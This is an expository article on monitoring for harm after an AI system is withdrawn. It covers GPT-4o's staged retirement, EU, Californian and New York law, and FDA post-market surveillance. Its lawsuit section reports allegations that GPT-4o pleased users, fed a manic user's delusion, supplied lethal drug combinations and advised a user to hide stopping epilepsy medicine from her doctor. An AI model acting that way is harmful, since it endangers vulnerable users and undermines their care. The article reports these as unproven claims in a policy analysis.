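# Monitoring for harm after an AI system is withdrawn from the market

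## How a discontinued AI system can still cause harm

Monitoring after withdrawal means continuing to look for harm from an AI system after its company stops offering it. Medicine has long done this with drugs and implants, because some injuries appear years after the last dose or operation. AI governance has mostly not done the same. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that current frameworks concentrate on systems in operation and treat a shutdown as a merely technical event.

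GPT-4o, a model that the American company OpenAI offered through its chatbot ChatGPT, shows why withdrawal is too early to stop monitoring. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after many of them protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing people. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had taken over and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

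Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI did not publish the total behind the percentage, but lawyers suing the company cite its own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000. The daily number was probably lower, since not everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week uses it every day. The daily number also leaves out people who had used GPT-4o earlier and moved on, and they matter just as much in monitoring for harm.

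### The lawsuits

Plaintiffs began suing over GPT-4o before its retirement and have continued to file new suits since. On 3 February 2026, ten days before the model was removed from ChatGPT, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases from several California counties (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The cases arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

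In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued over his death almost a year earlier, on 31 May 2025. They allege that GPT-4o gave him personalised drug combinations that killed him, as reported in PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). In June, a mother sued over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026) links that case to GPT-4o. By early July, Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, had also sued.

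The largest batch of complaints against OpenAI came on 13 and 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states' complaints cover much more than one model and mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), three of the private suits, over the death of a 15-year-old and the alleged psychosis of two other users, are likely to join the coordinated GPT-4o proceeding.

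*Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bowen Wan died on or about 12 February and was found on 14 February, the day after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Her parents sued on 27 October, alleging that from 16 January GPT-4o supplied a plan for her to stop her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days, and that ChatGPT advised her to hide this from her doctor. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Law360) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of in effect practising medicine without a licence. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed out that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. The withdrawal of that version is relevant to the risk for future users, but not to the risk for people who used it in the same weeks as Wan.

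These claims are all still allegations. In August a San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the team of lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, a judge ruled in April that a related claim pending in state court was not reason enough to dismiss the federal one, but did not rule on liability, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. As of 1 December, it was still undecided whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026).

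Lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm. A case reaches court only if something serious happened, somebody connected it with the chatbot, enough of the conversation survived to support the claim, and a lawyer took it on. The suits therefore cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-4o harmed people, or whether it did so more often than other models. However, they show that people can keep filing claims about a model for months after it is withdrawn, and that families and their lawyers currently do much of the work of finding harm.

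### What "discontinued" can mean

A discontinued system is an AI system or model that its provider, the company or body that develops it and supplies it under its own name, no longer offers to its users, whatever the reason. The term covers several different conditions. GPT-4o, for example, is gone from OpenAI's app, but developers can still buy access to it and build their own products on it. OpenAI currently lists the model as "deprecated", which means that the company has announced a shutdown date, in this case 14 January 2027, and customers can keep using the model until then. In early December 2026, a developer can therefore still run a product on GPT-4o, and the people who use that product may not know which model is answering them.

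OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o all at once. Several versions shared the name, and an August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists different end dates for them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model in custom GPTs, the assistants that customers configure in ChatGPT, for some weeks longer than everyone else.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | End date |
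|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | August 2025, soon reversed for paying subscribers |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 13 February 2026 |
| Developers' access, version called "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers' access, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 (date set in April 2026) |
| Developers' access, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

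Use may continue even after the date in the last row, because OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. There is therefore no single date when people stopped using GPT-4o, and a follow-up programme that took 13 February 2026 as the last day of exposure would miss some users.

Some systems disappear without a retirement notice because the provider puts a new model behind an old name. For example, OpenAI offers developers "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. In the 24 November 2026 entry of its *Changelog*, OpenAI reported swapping the model behind that name and promised to keep doing so regularly. Old GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT also now continue with newer models, so a user who returns to one may see the same history but get replies from a different system. If that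 user later reports a harm, the product's name will not identify the model responsible. Investigators will need the dates and a record of which model was running on each.

A system can also shut down along with the company that made it. There may then be no support address, no staff who remember how the system worked, and no certainty that anyone kept the user records.

A discontinued AI system is hardest to remove from use when its provider has released the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. In product safety, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall gets back, disables or takes out of service the copies that people already have. Switching off a model that runs only on the provider's own servers does both at once, which is perhaps why people in the industry rarely distinguish them. If the weights are downloadable, the provider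 can withdraw the model but cannot recall the copies people already have.

### Four ways harm outlasts a product

Delayed harm is harm that appears, or that somebody can recognise, only long after exposure, and the time in between is the latency. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, used GPT-4o during a manic episode in 2025 and alleges that it fed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) quotes him on how he came to see the chatbot's part in this: "Looking back through my chat logs". The episode was evident at the time, but he linked it to the chatbot only later, using logs that he might easily have deleted.

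End-of-use harm comes from losing the system. Users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI removed a model, and in January 2026 the company conceded that removing it a second time would "feel frustrating for some users". Protests and frustration don't by themselves show that anyone was harmed, but a person who had talked to the model every evening for a year lost something on 13 February 2026 that another user would hardly have noticed. End-of-use harm also occurs when staff lose skills while a system does their work, and can no longer do it well themselves once the system is withdrawn. Researchers have studied both kinds of loss.

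A discontinued system can also cause harm through past decisions that nobody corrects. Suppose a benefits office uses a faulty scoring program for three years and then switches it off. Every refusal based on a bad score still stands unless somebody reopens the file, and the score may stay in the record, where the next official or program will treat it as a fact about the applicant. In such cases the exposed person, meaning anyone who used the system or was the subject of a decision it helped to make, may never have known that the system existed.

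Copies and derived models are the fourth route to harm. OpenAI's schedule lets companies keep running versions of GPT-4o tuned on their own data until the underlying model shuts down in January 2027, eleven months after ChatGPT's users lost access to it. If GPT-4o had a dangerous behaviour, these versions may have it too, but tuning can also change a model's behaviour, so somebody would have to test each one to know.

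When monitoring has to start and whom it has to reach depend on the type of harm. End-of-use harm begins on the day of the shutdown, so a provider that has not arranged monitoring by then will miss the onset. Detecting delayed harm may require a way to contact people years later. For uncorrected decisions, the useful evidence is in the files of the deployer, the organisation that used the system in its own work, and the provider may have none of it. Unlike the other sources of harm, copies of the system still expose new people.

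### What a withdrawn system leaves inside an organisation

Frimpong's paper is the fullest attempt to classify what remains of a discontinued AI system. Frimpong uses "AI debris" to mean the institutional, social and technical remnants that persist after a system's active use and continue to influence decisions, legitimacy and the organisation's abilities. Frimpong separates this from technical debt, the engineers' term for shortcuts in a program that make it harder to maintain later. Engineers can fix technical debt while the system runs, but an organisation has to deal with debris when there is no system left to repair. Frimpong identifies six kinds of debris, each with a question that an auditor could in principle answer from evidence.

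| Kind of debris | What remains | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the organisation | Are outsiders still sceptical of it, whether or not the system affected them personally? |
| Accountability | Repair work that nobody owns | Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right today? |
| Capability | Lost skill and judgement | Could staff do the task competently now, without the system? |
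| Data | Wrong or skewed records | Do current records still contain classifications that the system produced? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Equity | Unremedied harm to identifiable people | Do particular people still bear unresolved harm from its past decisions? |

The questions help distinguish kinds of debris that are easy to confuse. For example, an office might restore its old procedure exactly and find that nobody remembers how to exercise the judgement it requires. This is capability debris without procedural debris, so retraining staff would help but rewriting the manual would not. Frimpong allows one observation to fall under several headings, with one marked as primary.

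How much of this has anyone actually observed? Frimpong relies on two cases of very unequal strength. For the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm helped to mark out families as suspected fraudsters, there is a parliamentary inquiry, along with government figures on compensation and an investigation by Amnesty International. The other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It rated applicants from one to five stars on the pattern of ten years of earlier hiring, and because most of those hires had been men, it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Press reports established the bias and the cancellation. Nobody has published an independent account of what the tool did to Amazon's later hiring, and Frimpong states openly that any lasting influence there is an inference from mechanisms. (The ending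 was untidy in this case too: a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.)

The cases support the typology unevenly. The Dutch record is relevant to legitimacy, accountability and equity debris. For procedural and capability debris, Frimpong offers only the Amazon case, so the support comes from plausibility and older research on how people lose skills to automation. Neither case covers data debris, which relies on general work about biased datasets. The less supported kinds could still be real, since organisations seldom publish what happens after they scrap a system and one would expect a thin record whether or not these kinds of debris exist. But the typology is more useful as a list of places to look than as a set of findings.

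Frimpong's typology and the shutdown protocol Frimpong builds on it suit hiring tools and benefits algorithms better than products that people use privately at home, such as chatbots. Frimpong is writing about institutions, and nearly all the test questions are for employers or public offices. A teenager who spent a year confiding in a chatbot leaves behind no workflow or contaminated case file. Of the six kinds, equity debris comes closest to covering this case, but its test concerns harm from a system's decisions, not its conversations. The typology also doesn't cover copies that are still running.

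### Three medical practices and an invented chatbot

Medicine offers better models for monitoring harm that happens to people one by one in private life. Pharmacovigilance collects and analyzes reports of suspected side effects, and it can continue after a drug has left the market. Device registries record who received which implant, so hospitals can trace the people who still have a faulty one when it is recalled. Cohort studies follow a defined group of exposed people, sometimes for decades and usually alongside a comparison group, to see what happens to them. Each practice depends on something AI providers may lack: reporters who know which product the person took, a record of who received it, or a group that agrees to stay in touch.

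Suppose that a provider retires a companion chatbot, a program designed for continuing personal conversation, after two years. Over that time it had one million regular users, 100,000 of them minors. A user who was 13 on the last day will not turn 18 for another five years, so for some of these minors, most of the period in which harm might appear comes after the shutdown. If the chatbot seriously harmed one regular user in a thousand, that would be 1,000 people, about 100 of them minors if the rate was the same at every age. Across a large country, probably no doctor would see more than one of them.

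## What the law already requires after an AI system is withdrawn

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York would require the provider of the hypothetical chatbot to look for the 1,000 people it seriously harmed. Some would require certain providers to keep documents for years after a shutdown, and one or two might require them to report a harm they happened to hear about. A new EU directive on defective products gives injured people up to 25 years to sue, but they have to notice the injury themselves.

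### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either do a sensitive job, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, or are part of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A consumer chatbot is usually neither. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission puts chatbots and "AI social companions" in a lighter class, whose providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

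A single feature can change a system's risk class. The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition, which *Article 3* on the European Commission's website defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A companion that judged a user's mood from the sound of her voice could therefore be high-risk, but one that used only her typed messages would not be high-risk on that ground. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression might also count as a medical device.

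Most of the high-risk duties have not started yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 December 2027 |
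| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities, including older ones that have not changed | 2 August 2030 |

Under a transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A retired system no longer changes, so the high-risk duties never apply to a hiring tool that a company retires in autumn 2027. The same is probably true of a scoring program that a benefits office already has and switches off before August 2030. Cooley reads the exemption as covering a whole type and model, which would let a provider keep selling copies of an old system without new duties.

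Commentators disagree about when two of the most relevant duties start, monitoring (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). The July regulation postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but both articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists them as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. For incident reporting, the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank give 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The bank's reading looks stronger because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, and the transitional rule exempts unchanged older systems from the whole Act except its outright bans.

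### Which of the Act's duties outlast the system

None of the Act's 68 definitions is for a retired or decommissioned system. The Act does define withdrawal and recall in much the usual product-safety sense, except that a recall concerns only systems supplied to deployers. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so on a literal reading the definition of recall excludes a teenager's companion app.

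Whether a duty continues after withdrawal therefore depends on the wording of each article. The table gives the most likely answers for a high-risk system that the provider has switched off everywhere.

| Article | Duty | Stated period | After a complete shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider keeps technical documents | 10 years from the system's first supply | Continues for the rest of the 10 years |
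| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer keep logs | At least six months | Continues until the last logs are old enough to delete |
| 20 | Provider corrects, withdraws or recalls a faulty system and informs others | None | Little left to correct, but the duty to inform may remain |
| 72 | Provider monitors performance | The system's lifetime | Probably ends |
| 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | Deadlines run from awareness | Probably continues, if the provider hears of the incident |

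#### Documents and logs

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and a few certificates available to the authorities for ten years after the system enters the market. A provider that withdraws a system after two years must keep the documents for another eight, but one that withdraws it after eleven years need not keep any. Protection after withdrawal is thus weakest for the systems sold longest, which have probably reached the most people. The requirement does not cover users' names, their conversations or the model itself. If the provider goes bankrupt, member states must set the conditions under which the documents stay available.

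The authorities also have less leverage over a system that has already been withdrawn. If the technical documentation is missing and the provider does not fix this, Article 83 in the European Commission's text lets the authorities restrict the system, recall it or withdraw it from the market. These measures would not deter a provider that has already shut the system down, so the real threat is a fine.

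Logs are the automatic records of what a system did, and they can disappear much sooner. The text of the Act in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*. The provider's rule doesn't mention a shutdown, so the period seems to run separately for each log. A provider that kept only the minimum could therefore delete its last logs six months after the system's last day. A user who wanted to reread old conversations after a year, as Michael Lines did, might find that the provider no longer had them.

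#### Corrective action

*Article 20* of the EU AI Act applies when a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system it has placed on the market breaks the Act's rules. The provider must bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

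The words "have placed on the market" can reasonably be read to include a system that has since been withdrawn, though this is uncertain because the duty to investigate applies to a system that "presents a risk", in the present tense. Suppose a company discovers, a year after retiring a credit-scoring tool, that it had marked down people from certain districts. Telling the lenders would still be useful, since they could reopen the refusals. Under either reading, the article does not require the provider to tell the people who were refused.

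#### Monitoring "throughout their lifetime"

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a follow-up duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on those systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". This means the lifetime of the systems, regardless of how long the users live or the company survives.

The Act does not define when a system's lifetime ends, so published answers are inferences. Article 12 in the European Commission's text also uses the word, requiring that high-risk systems be able to record logs over their lifetime. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, concludes in its guide to that article that the lifetime ends when the system is decommissioned, not when a supplier contract runs out.

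Other parts of the EU AI Act support this view. Under Article 72, the monitoring data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies, which makes little sense once the system has stopped. The Act also defines "performance" narrowly, as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a chatbot can perform well by that standard while some of its users get worse. The recital on monitoring, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the purpose of monitoring as improving systems and taking corrective action in time.

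The best argument that monitoring must continue after withdrawal comes from Article 3, where monitoring includes reviewing "experience gained from the use" of a system. A company can still learn from past use, and it may have a successor model to fix. But the review's stated purpose is to find out whether corrective or preventive action is needed immediately, and one phrase is weak support for a broad duty to follow former users.

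However, if the provider stops selling a system but hospitals or employers keep using it, its performance can still decline, and the monitoring duty most likely continues.

The monitoring plan might have settled some of this. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, including a list of what it had to contain, by 2 February 2026. The Commission then proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give businesses more flexibility. Under the July regulation, providers still need a plan, but the Commission only has to issue non-binding guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers what they will do when they retire a system, but a company that left the answer blank would only be departing from guidance.

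#### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets no end date for the duty to report serious incidents. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The duty covers systems "placed on the Union market", and a retired system was once placed on that market. If a provider learns in March that a system it switched off in January contributed to a death, the most natural reading is that it must report the death.

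The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines serious harm fairly broadly. The definition includes psychological disease that impairs significant parts of a person's life, such as day-to-day functioning. It also covers harm that the system causes indirectly. In one example, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to find. The provider has to report only if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident.

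The draft guidance also addresses evidence. After reporting an incident, a provider must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings. The Commission lists changing log files and overwriting training data among the things to consider. Deleting a retired model during an investigation would arguably count as altering the system. But the rule protects evidence only after somebody has reported an incident, and the provider may have deleted the model by then.

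This guidance is still provisional. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The firm expected further changes because the draft was full of placeholders. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment.

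The larger weakness is that the reporting deadline starts to run only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. While a system is running, complaints arrive through the app, and the monitoring under Article 72 should find other incidents. If the provider closes the app and stops monitoring, it still has a duty to report but loses both of these ways of learning about incidents. The appliedAI Institute notes that a deployer who cannot reach the provider has to report instead. This does not help with a chatbot that people used at home, because it has no deployer.

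### Companies that make the underlying models

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products. If the maker is based outside the EU, Article 54 requires its EU representative to keep the model's technical documentation available for ten years after the model reaches the market, whether or not the maker still offers the model.

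Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also track and report serious incidents. Article 55 sets no end date for this duty. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deadlines including ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to mental or physical health, followed by updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that have signed the code, at least, must therefore follow an incident that begins a week before a model's retirement until it is resolved. They also promise to keep incident records for at least five years and model documentation for ten years from the model's launch.

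GPT-4o has so far fallen outside these rules. According to the Commission's answers, they apply from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI plans to end developers' access to the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, more than six months earlier. The transitional rule does not mention models that a company retires before the rules apply to them, so it is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI would have to do about GPT-4o.

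The July regulation also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the model companies. The Office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, whether or not they are high-risk. It can order such a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power is the most promising tool in the Act for a retired chatbot, but the Office does not have to use it. The power is also meant for enforcing the Act, and it is doubtful whether that would cover keeping records to study what happened to users. The Office's power to fine these companies lapses five years after the infringement ends.

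### Up to 25 years to sue

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly counts software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive. Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Diagnosed depression could qualify, but sadness over losing an AI companion probably would not. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so systems first sold earlier, such as GPT-4o, generally remain under the old rules.

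The directive has three time limits:

- An injured person has three years to bring a claim, from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible for it.
- The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, whatever she knew. A substantial modification starts a new period.
- The ten years become 25 if she could not start proceedings in time because the injury was latent, meaning slow to show itself.

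If the invented chatbot launched after 9 December 2026 and ran for two years, ordinary claims would expire eight years after the shutdown. Claims for latent injury would expire 23 years after it, when the user who was 13 on the last day would be 36. Liability would therefore last much longer than any monitoring period in the AI Act, giving companies some financial reason to care about late harm.

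A claimant still needs evidence. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. But a company that lawfully deleted its logs years earlier has no logs to disclose, and it is unclear whether the presumption would then apply. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some models with downloadable weights.

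The directive is poorly suited to diffuse harm, meaning a small rise in a common problem spread over many people. Each person must show that a defect caused their own injury, although a court may presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a chatbot raised the rate of depression among its users from 10% to 11%, most of the depressed users would have been depressed without it, and few could show that it caused their depression.

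### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and focuses on disasters. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, among other things, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so a developer that keeps a retired model's weights would seem to remain responsible if, for example, they were stolen. But harm to a thousand people, one at a time over two years, is not a single incident, and SB 53 does not require developers to follow up with a model's users after the model is retired.

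SB 243, also in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots and would clearly cover the invented one. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law defines an "operator" as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a company that has closed its only chatbot is arguably no longer an operator. It might owe a final report on its last year, but the law has no express rule on this. People injured by a violation that happened before the chatbot closed can still sue for damages.

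New York's RAISE Act applies to large model developers from January 2027 and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep their safety protocols and test records for as long as they deployed a model "plus five years". No other clause in these laws sets a period that starts when deployment ends. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so developers should check the amended text before relying on the five years. Even the original clause covered only the developers' records and did not require them to monitor for harm to users.

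### What nobody has to do for the invented chatbot

Suppose that the chatbot works by text only, that its provider built it on another company's model, and that it had users in the EU, California and New York. The people it harmed could sue. Almost everything else would depend on the provider's goodwill. Under the AI laws and the directive described here, nobody would have to:

- keep a list of the one million regular users, or any means of contacting them;
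- keep their conversations, or a working copy of the chatbot, for later investigators (data protection law may in fact require the provider to delete some of this);
- run an address to which former users, parents or doctors could report harm after the shutdown;
- check on users in the first weeks, when distress at losing the chatbot would be most likely;
- find out over the following years how the 100,000 minors are doing;
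- compare former users with similar people who never used it, which is about the only way to detect diffuse harm;
- warn former users if somebody discovers a danger later;
- set aside money for any of this before closing.

The company that supplied the underlying model might have to report serious incidents, but it would have no direct contact with users and might never learn that one had occurred.

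If the chatbot also read moods from voices and became high-risk, the provider would have to keep technical documents for eight more years and logs for at least six months. It would also have to report any serious incident that came to its attention, but it would still have no clear duty to look for incidents. Medical device regulators in the United States can order a manufacturer to follow the patients who received certain products. None of these AI laws expressly lets an authority order a provider to follow a chatbot's users.

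## Deciding which systems need follow-up, for how long, and when it may stop

Unlike regulators under the AI laws, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a manufacturer to study what happens to patients once a medical device is in use, and the manufacturer must finish the study even if it stops selling the device. This power comes from Part 822 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Postmarket Surveillance*.

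### How a surveillance order works

The FDA can issue an order only for devices in the upper two of its three risk classes, and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
- the device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- patients use it outside hospitals and similar facilities to support or sustain life;
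- children are likely to make significant use of it.

The hypothetical chatbot is not a medical device, but if it were one in those classes, its 100,000 users who are minors would probably qualify it.

A device that meets a condition is eligible for surveillance, but the FDA also needs a "surveillance question", a specific issue for the study to settle. It can raise one while reviewing the device, at launch or years later. Once the FDA orders surveillance, the manufacturer has 30 days to propose a plan that includes the outcomes it will measure, the sample size and the duration, and 15 months to start. If the manufacturer does not carry out the plan, the FDA can seize the device, seek an injunction or fines, or press for prosecution. Seizure has no practical effect once the device has left the market, but the FDA can still use the other measures.

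Section 822.28, in *Responsibilities of Manufacturers*, requires a manufacturer to continue its approved surveillance plan "even if you no longer market the device". The manufacturer may ask the FDA to end or change the surveillance because sales have stopped, but it must continue unless the FDA tells it that it may stop. If the company changes hands, the duty generally passes to the new owner under section 822.26. Under section 822.27, a company that decides to close must tell the FDA within 30 days what will happen to the surveillance and who will keep the records. That section does not require the company to set aside money for the work.

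The time limit is the weakest part of the scheme. The FDA can order at most 36 months of prospective surveillance, in which researchers choose the patients at the start and follow them forward. An injury that takes six years to appear could easily fall outside an order. Longer surveillance needs the manufacturer's agreement, and a dispute panel takes up the case if the two sides cannot agree. In *Postmarket Surveillance* (2002), its explanation of the rule, the FDA attributes the limit to Congress's concern about burdensome long-term studies.

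### What happened with Essure

Essure was a permanent contraceptive implant for the fallopian tubes, made by Bayer. The FDA approved it in 2002 and, after many patient complaints, ordered a surveillance study in February 2016. Bayer had to compare women who received Essure with women who had laparoscopic (keyhole) tubal sterilisation. According to MedTech Dive, the plan was to enrol 1,400 women in each group and follow them for three years.

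In July 2018 Bayer told the FDA that it would stop selling Essure in the US at the end of that year. By 3 December Bayer had enrolled only 293 women with Essure and 498 in the comparison group of its study, and few more women were going to receive a device about to leave the market. The FDA accepted a smaller study but extended follow-up to five years, added blood tests and required Bayer to enrol everyone who received the device before it was discontinued. Enrolment closed at the end of 2019 with 340 women in the Essure group and 788 in the comparison group, as RAPS reported in *Nearly All Essure Devices Returned to Bayer*.

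Longer follow-up helps to find late harm, but it doesn't make up for missing patients if the harm is rare. If an injury affects one woman in a thousand, a group of 1,400 has about a 75% chance of including at least one case, compared with about 29% for a group of 340.

The study nevertheless found differences in common problems. MedTech Dive reported these interim results in 2023:

| Outcome | Essure | Tubal sterilisation |
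|---|---|---|
| Later gynaecological surgery | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lower abdominal or pelvic pain | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Abnormal uterine bleeding | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Only the Essure group had a device to remove, and those removals account for part of the gap in surgery. The women also chose their own procedure, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In October 2022 the FDA changed the study's status to "Progress Inadequate" because Bayer was losing touch with too many participants in both groups. A year later the FDA was satisfied with Bayer's efforts and changed the status to "ongoing", although the share of women who had left the study had by then risen from a third to half.

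Three years of follow-up would have been too short for Essure. The FDA examined reports of device removal from 2017 and 2018, and in those that gave both dates, the median time from implant to removal was about 4.5 years (*Problems Reported with Essure*). At least half of those removals therefore came after a three-year study would have ended. The reports are a skewed sample, since only half gave both dates and most came through lawsuits, but a separate study also suggests that short follow-up misses removals. *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers* gives that study's removal rate at ten years, for any reason, as 19.5%, against an interim 15.7% in the ordered study, where the latest removal came 56 months after placement. The FDA had extended the ordered study from three years to five to compensate for low enrolment, which happened to bring it closer to the time when women were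 having the device removed.

### Setting the length by when harm could appear

The FDA sets the length of follow-up more deliberately for gene therapy, which treats disease by altering or adding to a patient's genetic material. Its nonbinding guidance, *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), recommends different periods depending on what the product does in the body.

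| Product | Recommended follow-up |
|---|---|
| Vectors (carriers of genes) that insert themselves into the patient's DNA | 15 years |
| Genome editing | Up to 15 years |
| Herpes viruses that can lie dormant, and microbes that cause lasting infection | Up to 15 years |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors, which can work for a long time without inserting themselves | Up to 5 years |

The longest follow-up period is set because of the risk of cancer. Children in France and the United Kingdom received cells altered by a retroviral vector to treat an inherited immune deficiency, and years later a significant number of them developed a leukaemia-like disease. The FDA suggests yearly examinations for the first five years, then at least one contact a year, which can be a telephone call or a questionnaire. It recommends no long-term follow-up if the risk of delayed harm is low.

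There is pressure both to lengthen and to shorten these periods. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genome editing products* says that the FDA's separate guidance on genome editing recommends at least 15 years. The Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies 'On The Table'* reports that companies have complained about how hard it is to follow patients for so long, and that an FDA director said the agency was considering more efficient studies.

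The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses a similar logic for records. Manufacturers must keep a device's technical documents for at least ten years after they sell the last one, or at least 15 years for an implant, which stays in the body. Counting from the last sale protects the final buyers as well as the first, whereas the ten years in the EU AI Act run from a system's first supply.

In both regimes, the length of follow-up depends on how long a harm might take to appear, and the end of sales matters only because it fixes the date of the last exposure. Some harms take longer to appear than any of these periods, as researchers found when they followed people exposed before birth to the hormone drug DES. But nobody can follow everyone for a lifetime, so a long period is justified only when there is some reason to expect late harm.

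### Five questions for an AI system

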